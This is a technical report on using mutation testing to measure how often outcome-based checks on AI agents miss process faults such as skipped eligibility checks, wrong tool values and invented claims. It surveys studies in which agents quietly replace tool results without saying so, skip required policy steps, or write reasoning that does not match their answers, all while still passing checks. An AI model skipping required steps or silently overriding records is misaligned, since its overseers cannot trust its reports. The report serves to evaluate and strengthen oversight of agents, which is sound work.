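# Measuring whether outcome-based checks can detect corrupted reasoning in AI agents

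## What outcome checks see and what mutation testing measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It receives a goal, writes out its reasoning, calls a tool (such as a database lookup, web search or payment function), reads the result, and repeats until it gives a final answer. Developers mostly evaluate agents by their final results, such as whether the answer is right, the database holds the right entries, or the tests pass. These checks can pass a run in which the agent guessed, invented its evidence or broke a rule. Mutation testing, which software engineers developed in the 1970s to evaluate their tests, offers a way to measure how often this happens by planting known faults and counting how many a check catches.

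In a case from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a customer asks a support agent for a €120 refund. The agent's written procedure tells it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount, and reply. In a correct run, the agent follows every step, refunding €120 and sending a short reply. In another run, it skips the eligibility check and refunds €120 anyway. The order happened to be eligible, so the amount is right, and the reply matches the correct run's word for word. The support desk is simulated, and its refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, much as a real payments interface would.

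Nothing has gone wrong for this customer. But an agent that pays refunds without checking eligibility will eventually pay someone whose return window closed months ago, and a developer who looks only at successful results will get no warning.

### What each outcome check reads

The full record of a run is its trajectory. Mohammadi writes it as τ = (g, s₀, …, s_{T−1}, a), where g is the goal, a is the final answer, and each step s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t) consists of a thought, a tool call and the observation the tool returned. The correct refund run has six steps and the faulty one has five. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The term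 "outcome check" covers any test that reads only the result, whether that is the closing message or the final state.

The simplest outcome check is an answer match, which compares the final answer with a reference, exactly or by pattern. It suits questions with one right answer, such as a company's revenue last quarter. It gives the same mark to a figure the agent found in the accounts and a figure it guessed correctly.

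An end-state comparison checks what the agent changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates retail and airline service desks, with each task written so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the database ends up identical to that target and its messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the agent may look up anything in any order, but the only change it may make to the database is the return of a water bottle. The benchmark allows this freedom because valid conversations vary widely, and comparing databases spares the evaluator from judging each one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since the agent might issue the return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires.

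For code, the usual outcome check is a test suite. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives agents reported problems from public software projects and passes a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. The result depends only on how the finished code behaves in the tests, not on how the agent arrived at it or on any behaviour that no test exercises.

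The remaining kind of check is a second language model that reads the customer's request and the agent's reply and judges whether the agent handled the case well. It reads prose that a database comparison ignores, so it might catch an invented promise that a courier will come tomorrow. In Mohammadi's version, however, it has no access to the database. Suppose a restocking fee applies, and the agent refunds the full price but tells the customer the reduced sum. An end-state comparison fails that run, but the reply that the judge reads contains no error.

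The refund made without looking up eligibility passes all of these checks. The lookup doesn't change the customer's records, so the final database is the same with or without it, and the reply is the same too. When two runs give a check identical input, a fixed rule must return the same verdict on both, and a judge with some randomness must return each verdict with the same probability on both, however capable it is.

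Benchmark builders already know this. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which adopts τ-bench's scoring, acknowledges in a footnote that a single test of the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. It still uses only that test, for simplicity and to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. The alternative is a step check, which examines the intermediate steps. Anthropic's guide sketches one for a refund task, listing the tool calls the agent must make: verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100, and send a confirmation. The list does not include an eligibility check. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that a step check covers only the steps somebody specified.

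### Three meanings of "corrupted reasoning"

"Corrupted reasoning" can refer to a false statement in the agent's written reasoning, a wrong or forbidden action, or a flaw in the computation inside the model. In the refund case, a false statement would be a thought that reads "eligibility confirmed" when the agent has checked nothing. The forbidden action is the refund itself. Nobody can see a flaw in the computation directly. For example, the customer's angry tone might have led the model to grant the refund, and the model then wrote a paragraph about the return window. Every sentence in that paragraph could be true and every tool call proper, despite the flaw.

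An agent can misstate the policy in a thought and still take the right actions, or write nothing false and still skip a step. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its evaluation of customer-service agents. One of its tests checks whether the agent's actions complied with the policy, and another checks whether the agent described the policy accurately to the user.

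A reader who has the trajectory and a specification can in principle find false statements and forbidden actions, because both leave marks in the trajectory. Both are process faults, meaning errors or violations in the reasoning, evidence, tool use or procedure of a run, judged against a stated specification. For example, Mohammadi's refund tool accepts the unchecked refund, which is a fault only because of the written procedure. Where no explicit policy exists, Cao and colleagues use the agent's instructions instead. A process fault is silent if the run still reaches the required outcome and loud if it does not. A flaw in the hidden computation may leave no mark in the trajectory. Faithfulness, which is whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, is therefore a separate empirical question.

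### Mutation testing on a five-line program

To find out how many process faults a check misses, an evaluator needs runs that are known to be faulty. Software testers faced the same problem. When a test suite finds no bugs, the code may be good or the suite may be poor, so testers began adding bugs to the code deliberately.

Here is a small program that decides how much to refund:

```
def refund(price, days, window):
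    amount = 0
    if days <= window:
        amount = price
    return amount
```

The program passes both tests in its test suite. The first checks that an item that cost 100, returned after 10 days under a 30-day window, brings a refund of 100. The second checks that the same item returned after 45 days brings a refund of 0.

Changing `<=` to `>=` makes the program refuse the 10-day return, so the first test fails and the suite has "killed" this mutant. If `<=` is changed to `<` instead, the 10-day return still gets 100 and the 45-day return still gets 0, so the mutant survives. Yet it contains a real bug, because a customer who returns the item on day 30 exactly gets nothing. Its survival shows that the suite is missing a test for the last day of the window. Changing `amount = price` to `amount = amount + price` produces a mutant that is equivalent to the original. `amount` is always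 0 at that point, so both versions give the same refund for every price and no test can tell them apart.

The mutation score leaves equivalent mutants out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

This suite kills one of the two non-equivalent mutants, so it scores 1/2. A test for day 30 would raise the score to 1. *Where Does the Budget Go?* (2026) defines the score more loosely, as the proportion of mutants killed. Taken literally, that definition would give 1/3 here, and no added test could raise it to 1, because no test can kill the equivalent mutant. The stricter formula is harder to apply, because someone has to work out which surviving mutants are equivalent, and no general procedure can decide that for every program.

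Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a class term paper in 1971. *Mutation 2000*, a review by Offutt and Untch, identifies *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the work generally cited as seminal. As Cummings summarises the proposal in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (2019), the tester creates mutants by making single changes to the source code, adds a test whenever the existing tests miss one, and continues until the suite detects them all. A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change, such as swapping one comparison for another or deleting a whole statement.

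*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives an argument for why catching such small, artificial bugs matters. Let P be the program, f the function it ought to compute, and D the set of test inputs, and suppose that P(x) = f(x) for every x in D. That alone does not prove P correct. But suppose also that a competent programmer wrote P, so that either P or some program close to it is correct, and that for every program Q close to P that computes a different function, some x in D gives Q(x) ≠ P(x). If P were wrong, some such Q would be correct and would differ from P on an input in D. But P and Q would both give f(x) on all of D, which is a contradiction, so P is correct.

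A program has far too many close variants to try them all, so testers use only those that differ from it by a single change. They rely on the coupling effect, DeMillo and colleagues' name for the claim that tests which uncover simple errors are also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. Offutt and Untch report that the claim gained empirical support in 1992 and theoretical support in 1995. This work all concerns programs, and we can't assume that an agent's runs are one small error away from correct. Mohammadi notes that real runs fail in cascades, while each planted fault breaks one rule at one step.

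Mutation testing carries over to agents without much trouble. Offutt and Untch stress that mutation analysis measures the quality of the tests, and that testing the program is a side effect. Here the outcome check takes the place of the test suite, and the correct refund run takes the place of the original program. Removing the eligibility check from that run corresponds to deleting a statement from the program. An end-state comparison doesn't detect this mutant, but a rule that looks for a passed eligibility check before any refund does.

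### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Once some runs are known to be faulty, we can calculate two measures. The miss rate is the share of faulty runs that a check passes, P(pass | fault). The hidden-fault share is the share of passed runs that contain a process fault, P(fault | pass).

Mohammadi's experiment shows how much they can differ. The test set had 300 runs with a planted fault and 100 clean ones. A mid-sized language model judged each run from the request and the reply alone, and flagged 184 of the faulty runs and 33 of the clean ones. The first row of the table is calculated from those counts. The second applies the same pass rates to an imagined 10,000 runs, 5% of them faulty.

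| Runs | Faulty runs passed | Clean runs passed | Miss rate | Hidden-fault share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 75% faulty | 116 of 300 | 67 of 100 | 39% | 116 of 183, or 63% |
| Projection, 5% faulty | 193 of 500 | 6,365 of 9,500 | 39% | 193 of 6,558, or 3% |

The judge is the same in both rows, and only the supply of faults has changed. If f is the fraction of runs that are faulty, m the miss rate, and s the fraction of clean runs that the check passes, then

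hidden-fault share = m·f / (m·f + s·(1 − f))

A check that passes everything has m = s = 1, so its hidden-fault share is f. If the agent is careful, nearly every passed run will be sound even though the check has contributed nothing. Because a low hidden-fault share may reflect the agent rather than the check, someone choosing between two checks should compare their miss rates. The hidden-fault share for the particular agent and kind of work is needed when deciding whether to rely on a run that has already passed.

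A check's miss rate also depends on which faults are injected. Mohammadi's judge missed none of the 50 runs in which the agent stopped early and sent a holding message, but it missed 33 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. The 39% figure probably makes the judge look better than it is, because a judge that flags a third of clean runs will also flag some faulty ones for reasons unrelated to the fault.

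Planting faults can estimate a miss rate, but it cannot by itself give a hidden-fault share, because the experimenter chose how many faults to plant. Audits of real successes do give a hidden-fault share. Cao and colleagues, for example, report that 27–78% of the successes on τ-bench concealed violations. Calculating a miss rate from such an audit would also require counting the violations among the failed runs.

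## How a faulty step can leave the outcome unchanged

A fault in a program does not always make a test fail. Teaching material from George Mason University lists four conditions that must all hold for a tester to observe a failure. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must put the program into an incorrect state, the incorrect state must spread to the output or final state, and the tester must check an incorrect part of the result.

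*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) illustrates these conditions with a subscription account that holds 10 units of money. Charging a month's fee empties the account and activates the membership. A mutant alters a later comparison so that a balance of exactly 0 cancels the membership. The test reaches the altered line, the membership wrongly becomes inactive, and it is still inactive when the test ends. The test still passes because it checks only whether the charge went through and whether the balance is 0.

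Du and colleagues then measured each stage in ten Java projects, over more than 1.1 million test runs that executed a mutation. Depending on the project, the mutation altered the program's state in 64.3–94.1% of those runs, and 84.9–92.6% of the alterations lasted to the end of the test. When an alteration lasted, the test failed in 60.3–95.2% of runs in nine of the projects, but in the tenth most of these runs passed. Many of the surviving mutants therefore caused visible changes in state that no test checked.

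### The same conditions in an agent's run

A fault can't affect the outcome if the run never reaches it. If a refund agent's instructions contain a wrong rule about restocking fees, the agent will behave correctly until a customer returns an item that has a restocking fee. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models and found that removing a tool took effect in only 71% of trials, and renaming one of its parameters in only 74%. In the other trials, the agent never called the affected tool. Kraishan excluded them because a fault that never took effect would otherwise look like one the agent had overcome.

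The fault must then alter the state. An agent's state consists of the text the model has read so far, which shapes its next action, and the environment, such as the support desk's database. Skipping the eligibility check leaves one observation out of the text but does not change the database.

An alteration spreads only if it changes a later action or the final reply. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of e-commerce agents, describes a case in which a tool reports an average watch time of 77 seconds instead of 64, or the reverse. Both figures are above a 60-second threshold, so the agent does the same thing in either case. Skipping the eligibility check also leaves the later actions and reply unchanged, because the order was eligible.

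Finally, a check can detect a fault only if it covers the part of the outcome that changed. In Kraishan's experiment, a corrupted value that an agent read but never wrote to the environment could change what the agent told the user without changing the environment's end state. An end-state comparison would not detect that change.

A language model agent rereads the earlier record at every step and may disregard, work around or correct a wrong value in it, whereas an ordinary program carries the value forward mechanically. The same fault can therefore spread in one agent run and disappear in the next.

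### Checking before or after the alteration spreads

Software testers have distinguished strong mutation testing from weak since 1982. Under the strong form, a test detects a mutant only if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. Under the weak form, the altered component only has to compute a different value at least once while the test runs.

The refund program from the previous section shows the difference between weak and strong mutation testing. Suppose a customer returns a free gift, priced at 0, after 10 days. The original's `days <= window` is true, but the mutant's `days >= window` is false. Weak mutation testing counts this difference as a detection. But both programs refund 0, so the mutant survives strong mutation testing.

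Weak mutation testing takes less computation because one execution can cover many mutants, and it shows which values a component needs to receive. But a test can satisfy it without exposing the bug in the output.

An outcome check on an agent works like strong mutation testing, and a step check works like weak mutation testing. Mohammadi makes the same connection and labels each planted fault by whether it reaches the judge's input. The usual drawback of weak mutation testing is that it counts faults that never affect the output, but for agents this is partly an advantage. A developer wants to know about the skipped eligibility check even though it changed nothing for this customer. But harmless differences also show up in the steps, so a step check has to decide which differences are faults.

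### Why a better judge cannot help when the inputs are identical

Let V(τ) be whatever a check reads of a trajectory τ, and let q(v) be the probability that it flags a run when it reads v. For a faulty run τ and its clean parent τ₀,

P(flag | τ) − P(flag | τ₀) = q(V(τ)) − q(V(τ₀))

If V(τ) = V(τ₀), the difference is zero for any q. Using a more capable model, rewriting its instructions or taking a majority vote over several verdicts only changes q. A more suspicious judge will flag faulty runs and their clean parents more often by exactly the same amount. When Mohammadi set a reply-only judge to always choose the most probable next word, its verdicts, stated confidence and explanations were identical within each of the 151 pairs with matching inputs.

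The result holds only for a particular V. A judge that can see the database, call tools or read the steps has a different V, and the two runs may differ under that V. A judge that could see the database would detect a refund of the wrong amount. It would still need the steps or a log of the tool calls to detect the skipped eligibility check.

The exact match between faulty and correct replies is also partly a product of the experiment. Mohammadi's fault injector keeps the correct run's reply word for word in two-thirds of the planted faults, a share chosen for the experiment rather than estimated from practice. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, none of its 60 replies matched the scripted ones. When replies vary, the argument still holds if the fault leaves the probability of each possible reply unchanged. If agents that skip steps also tend to write vaguer replies, a judge could learn to flag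 vagueness and do better than chance, but it still could not identify the missing step.

### How the right outcome survives

Sometimes the environment permits the fault, as Mohammadi's refund tool does. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* introduces *APIFault*, a method that creates a harder case by making a lookup fail when the agent needs it to justify a change. In simulated airline tasks, agents trying to recover from the failure could complete the task while changing records without supporting evidence.

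An agent can reach the right outcome by guessing the usual answer. If 95 of every 100 refund requests are eligible, an agent that always pays without checking will be right 95 times. Two errors can also cancel each other out. An agent might leave a €20 delivery charge out of a refund, then add €20 for a discount it misread, and arrive at the correct €120. Mohammadi's injector makes only a single edit, so it cannot plant such a pair of errors.

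An agent may also have the same fact from another source, such as a second search result or the model's own memory. Or it may notice the error and repair it, which is common in successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, reports that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), 403 of 1,400 runs with full marks contained an error. Finally, the model may work out the right value again without mentioning that anything was wrong. Experiments that corrupt one piece of a run and let the agent continue show how common these routes are.

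### When a tool returns a wrong value

In several of these experiments, "silent error" means a wrong value that arrives without an error message, whether or not it changes the outcome. This report calls such values "unannounced" to distinguish them from silent faults.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Wrong whole-number results were off by 1 or 2, or had two neighbouring digits swapped. The instructions did not mention that the calculator might be wrong. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and its final answer was correct.

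Each of the eight models attempted 500 problems twice. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns include a corrupted result only if the researchers' software could determine how the model later used it. In the remaining cases, the model replaced the value after repeating the calculation or commenting on the result.

| Model | Accuracy, first result correct | Accuracy, first result corrupted | Wrong value used | Wrong value quietly replaced |
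|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.4% | 23.6% | 63% | 37% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 88.8% | 75.8% | 10% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 88.0% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.2% | 90.1% | 3% | 42% |
| nemotron-3-ultra | 87.7% | 79.3% | 2% | 10% |

The accuracy columns compare runs by whether the first calculator result was corrupted. Comparing runs by whether they had any corrupted result would make the corruption look more harmful than it is, because a struggling agent makes more calls and so meets more corrupted results. For nemotron-3-ultra, that comparison gave a gap of about 26 points, while comparing runs by the first result, where corruption was random, gave 8.4 points. The quiet-replacement figures are rougher because they rely on a list of phrases that signal the agent noticed the corruption. Two annotators who reviewed a sample without seeing the labels confirmed 75–87% of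 the flagged replacements, but the flag found only 50–71% of those they identified.

Models can correct a calculator's wrong result without reporting it because they can do the arithmetic themselves. Adeniji and colleagues tested what happens when models can't work out the right value, using 280 chemistry questions that depend on energies and other molecular properties retrieved from a database. Five models used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 cases, and they repeated a corrupted lookup in only 2 of 718. When the first retrieval was wrong, accuracy fell to 2–4%. The models also used 63% of the same calculator's wrong results in the chemistry task, compared with 11% in arithmetic. The size of that increase is uncertain because the chemistry task used less familiar numbers and somewhat different corruptions.

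Faults in the molecule search did less damage. Four models used the wrong molecule in only 10–21% of cases. They often avoided the fault without detecting it, because they had passed the intended molecule's name straight to the retrieval tool and never needed the search result.

How often an agent still reaches the right answer depends heavily on whether it can find the correct value elsewhere. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, Mittal (2026) took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and replaced one tool result that the answer depended on. Later tool calls worked normally. Across 3,175 altered runs on three models, 87.5% of the runs judged still reached the right answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of runs, depending on the test condition, and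 Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. The models often noticed missing or irrelevant evidence but usually missed false evidence that was fluently written.

RITE reports much lower survival rates. Zhang and colleagues took recorded runs from nine e-commerce workflows and stopped them at 167 points. At each point, they kept the earlier history the same, gave the agent the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure, and let it continue. The agent could get the correct value by calling the original tool again. Ten models completed 72–83% of the tasks when given the correct value, 51–56% after an obvious failure and 28–40% after a plausible wrong value. The survival rates are probably lower because Zhang and colleagues wrote the questions so that the answer would depend on the corrupted value, and because a model is less likely to know a shop's internal records than a fact from Wikipedia.

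In RITE, agents identified an anomaly and acted on it in only 21–34% of runs with a wrong value, depending on the model. Every model succeeded in a larger share of these runs, so some successes came from runs in which the agent never challenged the value. Even agents that noticed the problem often failed. Those that called the original tool again completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that did not. Some retrieved good evidence but then replaced it with a rule of their own or added claims it did not support.

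Comparing end states can miss nearly all the effects of a faulty step. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks involving files, trading, travel booking and other services, using Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model 60.4% of the time, while two clean runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. A check that flagged every departure from a clean run's end state would therefore flag 39.6% of the corrupted runs and 36.7% of the clean ones.

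Corruption often does make the outcome worse. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered user requests, written procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant material or making something incorrect. They tested ten models on 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and on 25 tasks spanning several software applications. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the others. The researchers also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. Of these, 27 contained no remark by the model that anything might be wrong. The researchers did not audit the successful runs in the same way, so we don't know how many of those also involved an unnoticed fault.

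### When the thinking is wrong but the answer is right

Corrupting the model's own reasoning gives a similar result without any tools. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the thinking that models write out before giving a separate final answer, then let the models continue. In one example, DeepSeek's R1-32B carried the error through its thinking to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct final answer, $18.

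Three sizes of R1 did this in 55–78% of cases on school arithmetic and 41–59% on harder mathematics. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases on the school problems. Qwen3-4B made open corrections more often, fixing 42.7% of the errors in its thinking on the school problems and 81.9% on the harder ones. It still reached the right answer from uncorrected thinking in 20.1% of cases on the school problems and 10.8% on the harder ones.

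The models might have memorised the answers to these public problems, so Phan and colleagues wrote new problems, and the models still recovered. The models might also have ignored their thinking and solved the problem afresh, but they still recovered when the researchers hid the original question, and when the researchers made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". That opening encourages a model to use the earlier text but can't force it to. A later section discusses whether written reasoning produces the answer at all.

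These recoveries were rare when the models made their own mistakes. At most 1.9% of ordinary runs had wrong thinking followed by a right answer, partly because the thinking was seldom wrong. But R1-8B's thinking was wrong in 17.5% of its runs on the school problems, and only about one in nine of those runs ended in a right answer. A model can easily detect that 3 + 4 is not 6, while its own mistakes are more likely to involve steps that are difficult for it. Tests with planted slips like this therefore probably overestimate how often a real reasoning error leaves the answer unchanged.

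Errors can also last through a longer task. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compares clean and altered runs of agents solving scientific problems over several turns. Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present at the final turn and 17.1% had disappeared. These effects are differences in the run's information, reasoning and progress, so they can persist without making the final answer wrong.

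### Telling repair from luck

An agent that finds an error and corrects it may be working as its developer wants. In *Failure as a Process*, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, while in 37% of failed runs they did so before recovery became impossible. Penalising every run that contains a mistake would also penalise runs in which the agent corrected it.

After a faulty step, the outcome can still be right because the agent repaired the fault, or by luck, because the fault didn't matter in that case. Testing a different case can distinguish repair from luck. Suppose two agents both skip the eligibility check at first, but one goes back and does it before paying. Both correctly refund an eligible order. If the order's return window has closed, the agent that went back will refuse the refund, and the other will pay it.

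Quiet replacement, where a model substitutes its own value without saying so, is harder to classify. Using 6 when a calculator gives 5 for 2 × 3 is sensible. But if the tool is a laboratory instrument or a financial ledger, the model is replacing a record with its own expectation, and the run looks just as successful. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) gives some reason to treat open and unacknowledged recovery as different processes. Across its experiments, changes that increased open recovery reduced unacknowledged recovery, and vice versa.

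The trajectory does not always show which one occurred. Adeniji and colleagues used a rule that counted any repeated calculator call as verification, even when the model was stuck in a loop. The rule's agreement with a human reviewer was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two annotators who did not see the rule's labels agreed with each other no better.

A specification can settle some of these cases by stating when a correction still counts. Suppose a rule requires an agent to check eligibility before issuing a refund. An agent that forgets the check at first but runs it before issuing the refund has followed the rule, while one that issues the refund and then checks has broken it, even if the order turns out to be eligible.

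## Ways to plant faults in an agent's run

An evaluator can plant a fault in the agent's configuration, in the record of a finished run, or in a run still under way. If the evaluator edits a finished record, the agent cannot react, so a check that passes the edited record has missed the fault. If the agent runs after the fault is planted, a pass may instead mean that the agent avoided or repaired the fault.

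Suppose an evaluator plants a fault in each of 100 live runs, and an outcome check passes 70 of them. If the agent repaired the fault in 50 of those 70, then 50 runs are still faulty. The check passed 20 of these faulty runs, so its miss rate is 40%. If the check had passed 70 of 100 edited records instead, its miss rate would be 70%.

### Changing the configuration

Here the evaluator starts with the agent's definition, changes one part of it, and runs the resulting agent on the same tasks as the original. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines an agent as A = (π, 𝒯, μ, ω), where π is the prompt, 𝒯 the set of tools, μ the language model, and ω the orchestration logic, which controls the order of steps. A mutation operator must change exactly one component. AgentAssay has twelve operators in four classes:

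- **Prompt:** replace an instruction word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text, or delete an instruction.
- **Tool:** remove a tool, reorder the list of tools, or put misleading information in a tool's description.
- **Model:** substitute a different model of similar capability, or an older or weaker one.
- **Context:** cut the input short, add irrelevant documents, or reorder its parts.

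Bhardwaj recommends operators that range from subtle to severe and imitate changes developers make. But none of the twelve operators alters the orchestration logic or the agent's permissions.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes fourteen operators that change the agents and their instructions, the tools each agent may or may not use, and which agents can hand a conversation to which others. In one airline workflow, the agent that answers general questions must not change seat bookings. A mutated version of the workflow lifts that ban, and most customers still get the same answers as before. In this set-up, deleting the prohibition alone left the tool unusable, so the mutation also had to add it to the list of allowed tools.

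A configuration mutant shows whether a test suite would detect a particular change to the agent, which is useful to a developer about to release a new prompt. It is less useful for measuring a check's miss rate, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which runs will contain a fault, or where. If we delete "confirm eligibility" from the refund agent's prompt, the agent may skip that step, or it may still use the eligibility tool because the tool is in its list.

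### Editing a finished record

In this method, the evaluator copies the record of a successful run and changes one step in the copy, keeping the two records otherwise as alike as possible. The agent does not run again, so the pair tests only the check. The evaluator can use the same pair to test any number of checks.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, used this method on a metric that counts a mathematical solution only if its answer is right and a judge model approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions and made four corrupted copies of each. For one kind of copy, they replaced a single number between 40% and 70% of the way through the solution with a near miss, such as the same number with two digits swapped. They never changed a number that appears in the question or the final answer, so the answer stays correct, and a judge can't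 find the error by reading only the first or last step. All three judges accepted these copies about as often as the originals.

The drawback is that the steps after the edit come from an agent that never encountered the fault. In one of Mohammadi's mutants, the refund agent asks for the policy on an invented product code, and the lookup fails. The record then continues to the eligibility check as if the lookup had succeeded, whereas an agent that met the fault during its run might have seen the error and tried again.

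### Changing a live run

To see how an agent reacts to a fault, the evaluator changes one thing partway through a run and lets the agent continue. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this in τ-bench's retail and airline domains, using only tasks the agent had first completed without a fault. Three of its operators alter one field in a tool's output: a flight's return date, a payment type or a product option. The fourth blocks a change to a reservation while the tool reports success. The database stays accurate, so an agent that reads the reservation again can see that nothing changed.

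The same planted fault can test different things in different agents. When the tool falsely reported success, gpt-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation before it had relied on the report in all 29 of its runs, while deepseek-v4-pro didn't see it in any of its 30. Across the five agents, 101 of 141 runs relied on the false report, but the agent had already seen the evidence against it in only 17 of those. An evaluator who records only whether the agent relied on the report can't distinguish an agent that ignored the evidence from one that hadn't seen it.

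A live run also soon diverges from the clean run it is compared with. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the action a web agent had chosen at its first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs. Two clean runs can also differ, so the evaluator needs repeated clean runs for comparison, whereas with an edited record the evaluator knows the differences exactly.

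Two projects use live faults to build training data for models that find the cause of a failure. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces one action in a successful run and simulates the rest again. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model alter what an agent reads or produces. Both keep only the runs that then fail, which makes sense for studying failures but discards every silent fault. An outcome check that applied the same test of success would have a miss rate of zero on the remaining runs, however poor the check was.

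### Operators for the refund agent

The operators below cover seven kinds of fault. In every example, the customer should receive €120 under a 30-day refund policy, and does.

| Fault in | Operator | Refund example | Where to plant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Replace a figure in a thought with a near miss | The agent writes that the purchase was 21 days ago, although the order lookup gave 12 | Finished record |
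| Evidence | Make a tool return a wrong value | The order lookup gives 21 days although the database has 12, and the agent believes it | Live run |
| Tool choice | Replace a call with a valid but useless one | The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Finished record |
| Arguments | Replace an argument with an invented one | The agent requests the policy for a product code that isn't in the order | Finished record |
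| Preconditions | Delete a required step | The agent pays without checking eligibility | Finished record |
| Permissions | Let an agent use a tool reserved for another | The agent that answers customers pays the refund, which only the payments agent may do | Configuration |
| Final claims | Add an unsupported statement to the reply | The reply mentions a €10 voucher that nobody issued | Finished record |

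The tool-choice, argument, precondition and final-claim operators come from Mohammadi's fault injector. The other operators adapt edits by Taşaltı, He, Kahani and their colleagues to the refund desk. For the permissions fault, the evaluator changes what the software allows but still judges the run by the original written rules, because the payment would no longer be a violation if those rules changed too.

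### Building a valid mutant

A valid mutant contains one planted change at a known step and no accidental second fault. The evaluator gets its observations by running the tools rather than making them up, and nothing in the mutant reveals the edit.

To plant the missing eligibility check, Mohammadi's injector takes the clean run's list of six calls and deletes the fourth. It then resets the simulated support desk, makes the remaining five calls in order, and records whatever the tools return. Counting steps from 0, the two records look like this:

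| Step | Clean run | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up customer: found | Look up customer: found |
| 1 | Look up order: total €120 | Look up order: total €120 |
| 2 | Read policy: 30-day window | Read policy: 30-day window |
| 3 | Check eligibility: €120 authorised | Refund €120: paid |
| 4 | Refund €120: paid | Reply to customer |
| 5 | Reply to customer | |

The injector labels the mutant as having a skipped-precondition fault at step 3, then checks the new record to see whether the right refund still went through. In this example it did, so the fault is silent.

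Replaying the calls keeps the record consistent. If an edit removes a refund, for example, any later order lookup must show the order as not yet refunded, which an evaluator writing the observations by hand could easily forget. The evidence operator deliberately falsifies one observation, but every later observation should still come from the tools. Replay requires an environment that the evaluator can reset, which a log from a live payments system does not provide.

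An injector can easily add a second fault by accident. Suppose the order carries a 10% restocking fee, so the clean run refunds €108, a figure that first appears in the result of the eligibility check. If the injector deleted that check but kept the €108, the agent would refund an amount that appears in no earlier observation. A rule against unsupported figures would then flag the run without detecting the missing check. Mohammadi's injector avoids this by refunding the order total of €120, which appears in the order lookup. The customer now receives €12 too much, so the fault is loud. The agent's thoughts can also introduce a second fault. If the thought before the refund still reads "the eligibility check passed", the mutant contains a false statement as well as a missing step.

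Making only one change to a run lets the evaluator see which fault a check has caught. A mutated run in *Aegis* can contain errors in several agents, so a flag on the whole run does not show which error the check detected.

The labelled location of an omission depends on a convention. When Mohammadi's agent stops too early, the label places the fault at the last step the agent carried out, even though that step was correct. A judge that names the missing next step is therefore marked wrong on location. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding beforehand which answers to accept.

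The edit must also change something that matters under the specification. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's operator for swapping two agents' instructions produced no mutants in the airline workflow, because the two agents it could swap had identical instructions. He et al. require that information available to the agent can contradict the planted value. An order price that differs from today's catalogue price doesn't qualify, because no rule requires them to match.

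### How a careless edit gives itself away

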